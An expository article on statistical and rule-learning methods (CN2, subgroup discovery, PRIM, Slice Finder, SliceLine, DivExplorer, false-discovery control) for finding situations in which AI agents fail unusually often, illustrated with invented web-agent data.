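# Automated Discovery of Coherent Failure Regions in Agent Behavior

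## What a failure region is and how it is scored

Automated discovery of failure regions uses computer programs to find the kinds of situation in which an artificial agent fails much more often than usual. An agent here is a system that acts over several steps in an environment. It may be a language model with tools such as a browser or a command line, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that a computer has learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). Developers usually know their agent's average success rate, but the average doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in particular situations. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may fail on unrelated tasks, or it may fail most times a web page requires a date. The second fault is much easier to repair once developers find it.

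Programs that look for such situations date back to the rule learners of 1989. The newest, from late 2026, test whether a language-model agent's failures recur on new tasks and then group them by cause. All of these methods can report false regions and miss true ones. Measuring how often each error happens requires some definitions.

### Runs and failure labels

A run is one execution of an agent on one task or from one starting condition. The sequence of observations and actions in a run is called a trajectory, or a transcript when it is recorded as text. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

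A failure label marks a run as failed. It can come from a checking program, a reward threshold, or a human or model judge. In engineering, the label is often based on a formal specification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any violation of the specification along the trajectory as a failure. One of its example specifications forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

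Wrong labels can produce very convincing failure regions. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing to book a flight because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. In other tasks, the agent must write a script but isn't told where to save it, and the test checks only one path. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent is to be incapable. A search program would score a group of such tasks highly because the group is easy to describe and has a failure rate of 100%.

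Even with sound labels, the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a failure region for agents has to be defined in terms of failure rates. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses the older definition from software testing, a cluster of inputs that all make the program fail, which fits agents badly.

### Regions, slices and modes

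From here on, "failure region" means a set of situations that can be defined before the outcome is known and in which the agent fails much more often than usual.

A failure region has to be identifiable in advance, which rules out "runs with long transcripts" because a transcript's length is unknown until the run ends. Length is also a misleading sign of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and found that every agent took more steps when it failed. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks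 produce both long transcripts and failures, so a useful region has to name the property of the task that makes it hard.

"Markedly more often" needs a number, and the usual one is the performance gap. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define it for image models as overall accuracy minus accuracy within the group. For agents, success rates take the place of accuracy:

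gap(G) = (successes in all runs / all runs) − (successes in G / runs in G)

A group counts as a region if its gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The data don't determine that threshold, so the number of "true" regions an agent has depends partly on that choice. The gap is considered together with the support, which is the number of runs in the group, both failed and successful. A large gap on six runs may be due to chance, which significance tests can assess.

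Much of the literature uses the term "slice" for a subset of a fixed dataset that somebody proposes as a failure region. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that return slices. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) gives the example of a car detector that does badly on vintage vehicles. It requires that the model underperform on a slice and that the slice be coherent, meaning that its members share one describable trait or cause. These requirements are independent. A random handful of errors has an error rate of 100% but no coherence. Photographs of red cars form a coherent group, but the model may do no worse on them than on the rest of the dataset.

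A failure mode is a kind of error that several failed runs share. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026), a system that probes language models for weaknesses, formally defines a mode as a subset of the failures collected. It retrieves nearby successes only to mark where the pattern stops. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents and defines a mode as a description, the failures that fit it, and similar-looking failures that do not. One description reads "stops after computing without delivering the required file".

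A failure mode such as "the agent did not save the required file" is useful to an engineer, but it has no failure rate. It describes what the agent did, so it cannot be used to sort future tasks. The condition behind the error, that the task requires a file, describes a situation. Counting every run with that requirement, including those where the agent saved the file, would turn the mode into a candidate region.

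### A web agent with invented data

The figures in this example are invented, and later sections return to them. A web agent makes 1,000 runs and fails 200. Before each run, the log records whether the task is long, measured by the number of steps in a reference solution, and whether it takes place on a shop site with a date field.

| Group (invented data) | Support | Failures | Success rate | Performance gap |
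|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | – |
| Long tasks | 400 | 120 | 70% | 10 points |
| Shop sites with a date field | 50 | 30 | 40% | 40 points |

The date-field group would pass a threshold of 20 points, which Johnson and colleagues use as an illustration, but the long tasks would not. Both would pass a threshold of 5 points.

Now suppose that the developer keeps only the 200 failures. Long tasks make up 120 of them, or 60%, which looks damning. But if 600 of the 1,000 runs had been long, the same 120 failures would amount to a failure rate of 20%, exactly the agent's average, and there would be no region. The missing quantity is visible in Bayes' rule:

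failure rate in G = (share of failures that lie in G) × (overall failure rate) / (share of all runs that lie in G)

For long tasks this gives 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.30. Only the first factor can be computed from failures alone. The last one requires knowing how many successful runs also lie in G.

A cluster built from failures alone has a worse problem, because its apparent failure rate is always 100%. This is called the selection effect, which inflates a group's apparent failure rate when a method gathers its members because they failed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% could persuade its user that the model is wrong on all of them. In the web-agent log, the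 30 date-field failures alone would suggest that the agent always fails on date fields on shop sites, when it succeeds in 20 of 50 such runs. The remedy is to write down a description of the cluster, collect every run that matches it, and recalculate the failure rate.

The literature does not always distinguish failure regions from failure modes. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard setting as algorithms looking for groups within a set of error cases. These groups are failure modes, whatever they are called, until someone also counts the successes.

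Comparing results between papers takes some care, because not all of them measure the gap against the same baseline. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) subtracts the error rate outside a group from the rate inside it and calls the difference the lift. In one of its audits, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% wrong when a chain of three lookups led from project to answer and 7.5% wrong when one lookup was enough, a lift of 57.5 points. The performance gap for the same group is only about 29 points, because half of the questions belong to the group and raise the overall error rate. In general, the gap equals the lift multiplied by the share of runs outside the group, so it understates large regions. For the invented date-field group the gap is 40 points and the lift is 42, while for long tasks they are 10 and 17.

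### Searching a log and generating new runs

Some methods only regroup the existing runs in a fixed log. This takes little compute, and the log includes successes as well as failures, so both can be counted. These methods are limited by support, the number of relevant cases in the log. If the agent encountered only 50 date fields, no algorithm can learn much about date fields that also ask for a return date.

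Other methods generate new runs to look for failures. Corso and colleagues separate three aims for such work in simulators: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most probable one, and estimating the overall probability of failure. When a program steers towards failures, the share of its runs that fail reflects the steering as much as the agent. Turning the results into a probability requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs in the real environment. *ProbeLLM* also steers towards failures, choosing each new test based on earlier results. Its stated objective rewards distinct failure modes and, up to a cap, the number of failures behind each, but does not include a failure rate.

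The two approaches combine well. If a search of the log suggests that the agent often fails on date fields, the developer can write 100 new date-field tasks and run the agent on them. The developer chooses these tasks before seeing whether the agent fails on them, so their failure rate is free of the selection effect.

### The parts of a method

Every method in this field has three parts, although authors divide them up differently. The first is a representation of the runs, which may be a table of recorded attributes or an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. The second is a language for describing groups of runs, using conditions on attributes ("shop site and date field"), a shape in the embedding space, or an English sentence. The third is a score that ranks the candidate groups.

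The first two parts determine what a method can find. If the log does not record date fields and the embedding does not reflect them, no search can find the date-field group. The score sets the order in which the user sees the regions. Ranking by performance gap puts the date-field group first. Plumb and colleagues instead rank their method's output by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which gives the long tasks 0.3 × 120 = 36 and the date fields 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the long tasks come first. Neither ranking is wrong, but they weigh size and severity differently. Formulas that make this trade-off are called quality functions.

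### Matching reported regions to true ones

Suppose that somebody knows all of an agent's true failure regions, say because they built the faults in deliberately. Scoring a method then means comparing its reports with that list, and reports rarely match exactly. Plumb and colleagues handle this with two thresholds. For a reported region R and a true region T,

precision(R, T) = (runs in both R and T) / (runs in R)

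R belongs to T if this precision is at least p. Several reports may belong to the same true region, and they count jointly:

recall(T) = (runs of T that lie in at least one report belonging to T) / (runs in T)

The method has found T if the recall is at least r. Pooling the reports is a sensible piece of leniency, since a user who reads "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the trouble is zebras. The two headline figures follow:

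discovery rate = (true regions with recall of at least r) / (all true regions)

false discovery rate = (reported regions that belong to no true region) / (all reported regions)

In this example, the web agent's only true regions are the two groups in the table, and p and r are both 0.8. A method reports three regions. The first has 30 runs, 27 of them on shop sites with a date field (precision 0.9). The second has 20 other runs, 16 of them on such sites (precision 0.8). The third has 60 runs on news sites, 24 of which are long tasks (precision 0.4). The method has found the date-field region, because the first two reports together cover 43 of its 50 runs, a recall of 0.86. It has missed the long-task region, because the third report's precision is below 0.8. The discovery rate is therefore 1/2 and the false discovery rate 1/3.

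If p rises to 0.9, the second report no longer counts, recall falls to 27/50, and the discovery rate is zero, even though the method's output is the same. Plumb and colleagues used 0.8 for both thresholds on synthetic images and 0.5 on photographs, where discovery is harder. Discovery rates are comparable only between papers that use the same thresholds, and papers often use different ones.

Measuring the false discovery rate also requires a complete list of true regions. If the list is partial, a report that matches nothing on it may be false, or it may describe a real but unlisted region. The discovery rate would also cover only the known regions. No complete list exists for an ordinary agent, so the measured rates come from systems with planted faults.

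A developer can always compute the coverage of failures, which is the share of observed failures that fall in some reported region. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the documentation for an error-analysis tool, distinguishes a single group's "error rate", the share of the group that fails, from its "error coverage", the share of all errors that lie in the group. Long tasks cover 60% of the web agent's failures and date fields cover 15%. A method that reported only the long tasks would have the same discovery rate, 1/2, as one that reported only the date fields, but four times the coverage of failures.

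High coverage of failures is easy to get, since a "region" containing all 1,000 runs covers every failure but has a gap of zero. Low coverage need not mean that the method missed anything. A perfect report of both regions would cover between 60% and 75% of the failures, depending on how many of the date-field failures happened on long tasks. The other 50 to 80 failures lie outside both regions, and by assumption there are no other regions to find. Coverage of regions, called the discovery rate, measures how much a method misses, but nobody can calculate it directly for a real agent.

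## Searching recorded attributes with rules, 1989–2021

The oldest search methods start from a table in which each row is a run, each column is a recorded attribute such as task length, and one extra column holds the failure label. They search for conjunctions, meaning conditions joined by "and", whose rows fail unusually often, such as "long task and shop site". A developer can read a conjunction, count the successes that match it, and write new tasks that fit it. The same search works on a log of agent runs, although the early methods were designed for other data, such as records of patients and traffic accidents.

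### CN2

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, set out to learn if-then rules from noisy data. AQ, an older rule learner, kept adding conditions until a rule made no mistakes on the data at hand. CN2 tolerates mistakes. It builds one rule at a time:

1. Start with the empty conjunction, which every row satisfies.
2. Extend each conjunction currently held by every possible single condition.
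3. Score the results and keep only the best few. This is a beam search, and Clark and Niblett kept 15.
4. Note the best conjunction so far that also passes a significance test.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing is left to extend.

The winning conjunction becomes a rule that predicts the most common label among its rows. CN2 then deletes the rows the rule covers and searches the rest. When no conjunction passes the test, a default rule assigns the most common label to everything else.

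The score in step 3 is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the group's rows with label i. It is 0 when all rows have the same label and 1 when two labels split them evenly, so a lower score is better. The test in step 4 uses the statistic 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ) to compare the observed label counts fᵢ with the counts eᵢ expected from a random group of the same size.

In the invented web-agent log, both failure regions pass this test easily. The statistic is 22.5 for long tasks and 38.2 for shop sites with a date field, against a 99% threshold of 6.6 for two labels. But entropy is 0.88 for the long tasks and 0.97 for the date-field group, compared with 0.72 for the whole log, so both regions score worse than no rule at all. The single condition with the lowest entropy is "short task", at 0.57, because the agent succeeds on 87% of short tasks. CN2 favors regions where the outcome is easy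 to predict, and a fairly good agent mostly succeeds in those regions.

Clark and Niblett tested CN2 on three sets of medical records, training on 70% of each and testing on the rest. On the breast cancer set, which had 286 patients, their reconstruction of AQ fitted the training data perfectly with rules containing 208 conditions, and was right for 72% of new patients. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 71%. At its strictest setting, CN2 kept only 4 conditions and also scored 71%. They concluded that the data contained almost no significant link between attributes and outcome, which means nearly all of the 208 conditions described noise.

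### Dropping the aim of classification

A classifier has to predict an outcome for every row. A developer looking for failure regions doesn't need that, and requiring it can rule out useful descriptions. For example, the rule "long tasks fail" is wrong for 70% of long tasks, but it is still a useful description because the agent fails 120 of them, compared with the 80 expected from its average failure rate.

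Researchers in the 1990s made this a separate problem, which they named subgroup discovery. *EXPLORA* (Klösgen, 1996) searched a table for groups whose outcomes deviate from the overall pattern. *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* (Wrobel, 1997) defined the task precisely. The user supplies a language for describing groups, a quality function that scores them, and a number k, and the program returns the k highest-scoring groups. The groups may overlap, and most rows may belong to none of them.

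Wrobel's system, MIDOS, also searched databases of several linked tables. If one table held patients and another held hospitals, a typical finding would be that patients once treated in a small hospital suffered more complications. Agent logs often have the same structure. A run belongs to a task, a task belongs to a website, and the attribute that matters may be a property of the website.

### Quality functions

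The most common family of quality functions is

q = (n/N)^a × (p − p₀)

where n is the number of runs in the group, N the number in the log, p the group's failure rate and p₀ the overall failure rate. The difference p − p₀ is the performance gap. The exponent a controls how much size counts. MIDOS uses a = 1, while Klösgen (1999), in *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms*, gives a = 0.5 for Explora's basic rules and lets the user change it.

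With a = 1, the long tasks score 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.040 and the date-field shops score 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020, so the long tasks rank higher. With a = 0.5, the size factors become their square roots, 0.632 and 0.224, so the date-field shops rank higher, scoring 0.089 to the long tasks' 0.063. The ranking changes at a = 2/3.

Both settings have a natural meaning. With a = 1, multiplying q by N gives the number of failures beyond what the average rate predicts, 40 for the long tasks and 20 for the date fields. That is the right question for somebody who wants to raise the success rate. With a = 0.5 the score is proportional to how many standard deviations separate the group from a random sample of the same size: 5.0 for the long tasks and 7.1 for the date fields. That suits somebody who wants to know which effect is least likely to be luck. (Explora treated anything under 3 as random and anything between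 3 and 5 as a weak indication.)

So the choice of scoring function determines what counts as a discovery, at least when the program reports only the highest-scoring groups. Klösgen found that the choice mattered little when Explora listed every group that passed its test, because different functions produced nearly the same list in a different order. It mattered a lot when Explora suppressed groups that resembled a higher-scoring one, since a group that comes second under one function may then be left out of the report. Two developers who use different exponents on the same log can therefore get different failure regions.

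### Reweighting in CN2-SD

CN2's deletion of covered rows is also a problem when the aim is description. Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues (2004) point out in *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD* that only the first few rules come from the real data, while later ones come from the rows that earlier rules did not cover.

Suppose that half of the web agent's 30 date-field failures happened on long tasks, and that the program uses q with a = 1. Its first rule is "long tasks". A common variant of CN2 then deletes the 120 failures that this rule covers but keeps the 280 successes. All 80 remaining failures happened on short tasks, so the failure rate is 9.1% (80/880) in the reduced log but still 13.3% on short tasks. "Short tasks" now scores 0.029, well above the date-field group's 0.013, and becomes the second reported failure region, even though the agent fails less often on short tasks than it does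 overall.

CN2-SD keeps the covered failures but reduces their weight instead. In its simplest scheme, a failure already covered by i rules counts as 1/(i + 1), so after the first rule, each failure on a long task counts as half a failure. The weighted failure rate is 140/940, or 14.9%, and short tasks correctly fall below this average. The search then picks the date-field group, which scores 0.017.

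Lavrač and colleagues compared the versions on 23 public datasets. CN2 produced 18.2 rules on average, each covering 13% of the rows, while CN2-SD produced 6.4 rules covering 49%. A version that used the new score but still deleted covered rows produced 6.2 rules covering 31%. So the new score shortened the lists, and reweighting covered rows instead of deleting them added much of the breadth. Classification accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.4%, which was not statistically significant. The rules became broader and more unusual by the method's own measure, but the study couldn't check whether the groups were real because nobody had a list of the true ones.

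A test on British police records came closer to practical use. Lavrač and colleagues sampled about 2,500 accidents from each of seven police districts and showed the resulting rules to a traffic expert. The expert found nothing interesting in the rules from plain CN2 but was surprised by those from CN2-SD. In some of these, single-vehicle accidents had an above-average share of fatal or serious outcomes. The expert also explained that the severity code records only the worst injury in each accident, and that slight injuries reported later are not added to the data. The pattern may therefore reflect either road safety or the way injuries are recorded, and Lavrač and colleagues left it for further investigation.

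### Peeling a box

A condition such as "long task" depends on an earlier decision about what counts as long. When the attributes are numbers, such as the starting speed and distance of a simulated vehicle, the search has to choose the cut-offs itself, and a bad early choice can spoil the rest of the search.

*Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) proposed the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) as an alternative to the greedy searches of most rule learners. PRIM starts with a box around all the data. It tries shaving a thin strip, typically 5% of the remaining rows, off each side of the box, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest failure rate inside. It repeats this until the box reaches a minimum support. Shrinking the box to 5% of the log takes about 58 cuts of this size, compared with four or five if each cut halved the data, so one unlucky cut does limited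 damage.

The method outputs a sequence of nested boxes, as Duong documents for a software package in *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*. Unlike a single score, this sequence lets the developer watch the failure rate rise as the box shrinks and decide where to stop, instead of fixing the exponent a in advance.

### The size of the search

A conjunction can require a yes/no attribute to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so d attributes give 3^d conjunctions, including the empty one. For d = 20 that is about 3.5 billion candidates, far more than the number of runs in a log of 1,000.

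The crudest remedy is to limit the number of conditions in a rule. With a limit of four, twenty attributes allow only 87,441 conjunctions. This is close to the limit of roughly 100,000 candidates that Klösgen reports for Explora, which took about ten hours to search that many on a Macintosh with 32 megabytes of memory.

Another way to limit the search is CN2's beam, which keeps only the best candidates at each step. Twenty yes/no attributes give 40 possible conditions, so a beam of 15 produces at most 600 candidates per step and 12,000 per rule. However, the search can miss regions. Suppose that an agent fails on long tasks with a date field and on short tasks without one, but handles the other two combinations well. Neither task length nor the date field may be linked to failure on its own, so a beam search may discard conditions on both before combining them.

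Two kinds of pruning save work without losing any results. The simpler one uses support, the number of runs in a group. Adding a condition can only shrink a group, so if fewer runs than the minimum involve a date field, every longer conjunction containing "date field" can be skipped too. With 20 attributes, this rules out 3^19 conjunctions, a third of the search space.

The other uses an upper bound on quality. Wrobel noted that extending a group can't increase its size, and that its failure rate can't exceed 1. For a = 1, no extension of a group G can therefore score more than

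(n/N) × (1 − p₀)

Suppose the developer wants only the best region, and the program has already found the long tasks, which score 0.040. A group of 40 runs has a bound of 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the program can drop it and all its extensions. Counting failures instead of runs gives a tighter bound, because the best possible extension keeps every failure and excludes every success. The date-field group contains 30 failures, so none of its extensions can score above 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024.

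How well this pruning works depends on the score. With a = 0.5, the bound for the same 40 runs is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, far above the best score so far of 0.089, so the program has to keep searching. With a = 0, the bound is 0.8 for every group and prunes nothing. Scores that favour small, severe regions make the search require more computation.

Explora also had a riskier shortcut, which skipped all the more specific groups inside any group that passed the test because they were no longer considered interesting. Klösgen gives an example of the risk, in which a finding about men hides a stronger one about men over 60.

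### Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer

Around 2018, researchers began to apply this kind of search to the mistakes of machine-learning models. They only had to fill the label column with the model's error on each row instead of a fact about the world, and they called the groups slices. If that column held an agent's failures, the same programs would search for failure regions.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder. It compares the average loss (a measure of error) inside a slice with the average loss outside it, and divides by the spread:

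effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

Slice Finder reports a slice only if it reaches a chosen effect size and passes a significance test, with a correction for the number of tests. It examines all single conditions before any pairs, and among slices with the same number of conditions it examines the largest first. Like Explora, it skips the extensions of any slice that qualifies. It can use a decision tree instead, which is sometimes faster but misses overlapping slices because it splits the data into separate pieces.

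To test the method, Chung and colleagues planted errors by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. The exhaustive version recovered the affected rows more accurately than the decision tree on synthetic data, and both did far better than clustering. On a census dataset of 30,000 people, where the model predicted income, the top slice was married people (14,065 rows, effect size 0.58). The next two were husbands and wives, who together make up almost the same group. So three of the top five slices describe roughly the same problem, and the rule against extensions doesn't remove the repetition because "husband" is formally a different attribute.

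Chung and colleagues' most quoted efficiency result is that a 1/128 sample of the census data gave a relative accuracy of 0.88, measured against the slices found in the full data. This is weaker evidence that sampling finds small regions, because they score accuracy by counting rows, so the huge married slice largely determines the result. Another of the top five slices has 94 rows, and a 1/128 sample would contain fewer than one of them on average.

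Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's shortcut can hide the slices with the largest errors, and that its search doesn't guarantee the true top k. SliceLine returns to a single score:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (N/n − 1)

The first part of the score rewards severity and the second penalises small slices. SliceLine reports only slices with a positive score and, by default, at least 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. Its pruning combines both ideas from the previous section. A conjunction can't have more rows or more total error than the shorter conjunctions it extends, so the smallest row count and smallest total error among them give an upper bound on its score. SliceLine discards the conjunction if this bound is zero or less, or doesn't exceed the lowest score among the top k slices found so far.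 Sagadeeva and Boehm report that this pruning, together with a fast matrix implementation, makes an exact search feasible on real datasets with many attributes, even when the data exceed one machine's memory.

With the weight α set to 0.5, the program would return nothing, because a slice could score above zero only if it contained more errors than the whole dataset. Sagadeeva and Boehm nevertheless describe 0.5 as balanced, and their algorithm listing uses it as the default. More generally, α sets a minimum share of all errors that a slice must contain to score above zero. At 0.95, even a slice where the model is always wrong needs more than about 5% of all errors.

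DivExplorer, which Eliana Pastor, Luca de Alfaro and Elena Baralis published in 2021, takes the opposite approach to the trade-off. Its score, divergence, is the performance gap alone, regardless of group size. As the bound for a = 0 shows, this score can't be used to prune the search, so DivExplorer sets a minimum support and computes the divergence of every group above it. With the complete list, it can divide a group's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Pastor and colleagues report that the list also reveals conditions that reduce divergence when added to a group, which a program that stops at the first bad slice would miss.

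Applied to the web agent, with failure as the error, the scores disagree about as much as they can:

| Score (invented data) | Long tasks | Date-field shops | Reported first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only, a = 0 (DivExplorer) | 0.100 | 0.400 | Date-field shops |
| a = 0.5 (Explora) | 0.063 | 0.089 | Date-field shops |
| a = 1 (MIDOS, CN2-SD) | 0.040 | 0.020 | Long tasks |
| Effect size of at least 0.4 (Slice Finder) | 0.41 | 0.96 | Long tasks, as the larger slice |
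| α = 0.9 (SliceLine) | 0.30 | −0.10 | Long tasks only |
| α = 0.95 (SliceLine) | 0.40 | 0.95 | Date-field shops |

Raising α slightly, from 0.9 to 0.95, moves the date-field shops from unreported to first place. Anyone using these tools on an agent should probably run several settings and look at the regions that recur.

### Regions that the attributes cannot express

Exact search is guaranteed to find the best conjunctions only among the attributes in the table. If the web agent's log has no date-field column, the search can at most find a weaker signal through a related attribute. Suppose the log does record shop sites and contains 200 such runs. The 150 without a date field fail at the average rate of 20%, and the 50 with one fail at 60%. Shop sites as a whole then have 60 failures in 200 runs, or 30%. The search would report a gap of 10 points instead of the real region's 40, and the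 developer might spend a week examining shopping carts instead of date fields.

The form of the rules also limits which regions they can describe. A conjunction can't express "a date field or a time field" unless somebody adds a column for it, and PRIM's boxes fit badly around a diagonal region, such as one where speed is high relative to distance. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) shows that rotating the axes before peeling can improve the results, but each side of a rotated box mixes several attributes, which makes it much harder to read. Slice Finder's results were also hard to interpret on credit-card data with anonymised columns. One slice it found was a range of values of "V14", which is valid but gives the developer little idea of what to fix.

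Rules can only use the attributes that were recorded, and Clark and Niblett had already run into this limit in 1989. Their third medical dataset had 17 attributes for predicting which of 22 locations held a patient's primary tumour. They judged the attributes too incomplete for good rules, and none of the five methods they tried was right for more than 42% of new patients. They knew that every tumour had a location to find, but when a search of an agent's log finds no rule, the failures may be scattered, or they may share a cause that no column records. Within this family of methods, the only way to tell these cases apart is to add columns, either by hand or with a language model that proposes them, and each new yes/no column triples the number of conjunctions to search.

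## Telling real regions from chance

A search over thousands of groups will find some with high failure rates even if the agent's failures have nothing to do with the situation. Suppose that an agent fails on 20% of its runs everywhere. The probability that 10 unrelated runs contain 6 or more failures is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), summed from k = 6 to 10, = 0.0064

This probability is small for one group chosen in advance. But a program that examines 1,000 such groups will find about six that, by chance, look as severe as the date-field region in the invented web-agent log.

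The evidence for the date-field region is much stronger. If the agent's true failure rate there were also 20%, the probability of 30 or more failures in 50 runs would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both groups have a gap of 40 points and differ only in support. This kind of probability, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the group were no worse than average, is called a p-value.

*Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) showed how badly an ordinary significance test fails in a large search. Webb generated 100 datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 100 independent yes/no columns, so any rule the search found had to be false. The search program still returned its maximum of 1,000 rules for every dataset, even when each rule had to pass a test at the 5% level. Some of these rules predicted a value that appeared in 62% of the matching rows, though its true rate was 50%.

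### Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of groups. For 1,000 groups and a 5% level, each group needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. The chance of reporting even one false region is then at most 5%, however much the groups overlap.

The correction can also miss real regions. A group of 10 runs now needs at least 9 failures to qualify. If the agent actually fails 60% of the time in that situation, only about 5% of samples will reach that threshold, and the correction will miss the region in the rest.

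Webb argues that the developer should divide the significance level by the number of groups the search could have returned, not the number of tests performed, because a program that tests only the 100 most promising groups has already used the data to choose them. With 20 yes/no attributes and one to four conditions, there are 87,440 candidates, the threshold is 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the date-field region passes easily. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are 3.5 billion candidates, the threshold falls to 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the same region fails, so allowing more conditions can remove a real region defined by only a few.

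More than a million rules survived this strict correction on two of ten public datasets, though both were large (59,602 and 581,012 rows). Webb had expected almost none to survive on real data. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) recovered more true patterns by using different thresholds in different parts of the search space. For example, a developer could split the 5% equally among rule lengths of one to four conditions. The threshold for the 40 single-condition rules would then loosen to a p-value of 0.0003, while the threshold for four-condition rules would become about 3.5 times stricter.

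### Controlling the false discovery rate

A developer who plans to investigate 20 regions can probably tolerate two false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed for this. It sorts the p-values of all L groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

and reports the first r groups. If 20 of 1,000 groups have p-values below 0.001 and q is 0.10, the threshold at r = 20 is 0.002, so the procedure reports all 20. Bonferroni would require 0.00005 of each.

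The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be more lenient than an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. When Repantis and colleagues tested ten properties of their table-lookup questions, only four had p-values of 0.05 or less, but six passed Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10. The threshold for the sixth-smallest p-value was 0.10 × 6/10 = 0.06.

The share of reports that are false is guaranteed to be at most q when averaged over many repetitions of the search, but it may be higher in any single search. The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and tests of overlapping groups don't always meet its conditions.

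"False" also has a narrower meaning here than it does when matching reported regions to true ones. A group counts as a true discovery if the agent fails more often inside it than outside. By that definition, the group of all shop sites is a true discovery, although only shops with a date field cause extra failures. "Date-field shops visited on a weekday" is one too, even if the day is irrelevant. To filter out irrelevant conditions, Webb tests each rule against shorter versions of itself and keeps it only if it is significantly better than all of them.

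### Alpha-investing in Slice Finder

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values before it can identify any significant result. Slice Finder tests slices one at a time and stops when it has found enough, so Chung and colleagues used alpha-investing, which treats the significance level as a budget. The budget starts at, say, 0.05. Each test that finds nothing reduces it and each significant slice adds to it, so a search that keeps finding significant slices can continue indefinitely.

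This controls the marginal false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. However, the result depends on the order of testing. Slice Finder follows a "best-foot-forward" policy, which uses much of its budget on the early slices because they are supposed to be the most promising. It tests the largest slices with the fewest conditions first, so little of the budget may remain when it reaches a small, severe region.

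### Discovery on one half, testing on the other

The second remedy Webb studied is to search one half of the data without correction and test the candidates on the other half. The developer then corrects only for the number of candidates tested. This works with any search method, because the second half had no influence on which candidates the search found.

In the web-agent log, each half would contain about 25 date-field runs with 15 failures, which gives a p-value of 0.000014. If the search selects 100 candidates for testing, the threshold is 0.0005 and the region passes. It would pass even if the search had covered all 3.5 billion conjunctions, whereas the direct correction rejected it. But a region needs enough runs in each half. A region with 10 runs would have 5 in each half, and 3 failures out of 5 has a p-value of 0.058, which fails even an uncorrected test.

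Webb's experiments show the same trade-off. Splitting the data found more rules than direct correction on seven of the ten real datasets, mostly where the search space was large, and fewer on the other three. On synthetic data with known patterns, when the split version missed a true rule, it was usually because the search on the first half of the data had not found it.

Repantis and colleagues found a large difference in the first half of their data that mostly disappeared in the second. In LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, questions with a certain property had an error rate 36 points lower in the first half, but the difference was only 5 points in the second. They also measured how often their procedure misses real differences. It screens properties against randomly shuffled copies and then requires a difference of at least 10 points in the second half. In simulations with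 115 to 160 examples, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be 36 to 47 points to be confirmed about 80% of the time. An audit of that size can find a region like the date fields, but finding nothing is very little evidence that there are no milder ones.

### Shuffling the failure labels

Another approach is to measure how good the best chance region looks. Wouter Duivesteijn and Arno Knobbe published such a method in 2011, and Duivesteijn (2013), in *Exceptional Model Mining*, describes it in detail:

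1. Leave the attributes as they are and shuffle the column of failure labels, so that any link between situation and failure is accidental.
2. Run the same search on the shuffled log and record the best score.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Compare the regions from the real log with these chance winners.

The comparison with shuffled searches accounts for the whole search, including its beam width and minimum support. It is also less conservative than a Bonferroni correction when groups overlap. A thousand nearly identical groups are hardly more likely than one to produce a false positive, but Bonferroni corrects for a thousand tests. If no attribute is related to failure, a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed keeps the chance of any false report at about 5%.

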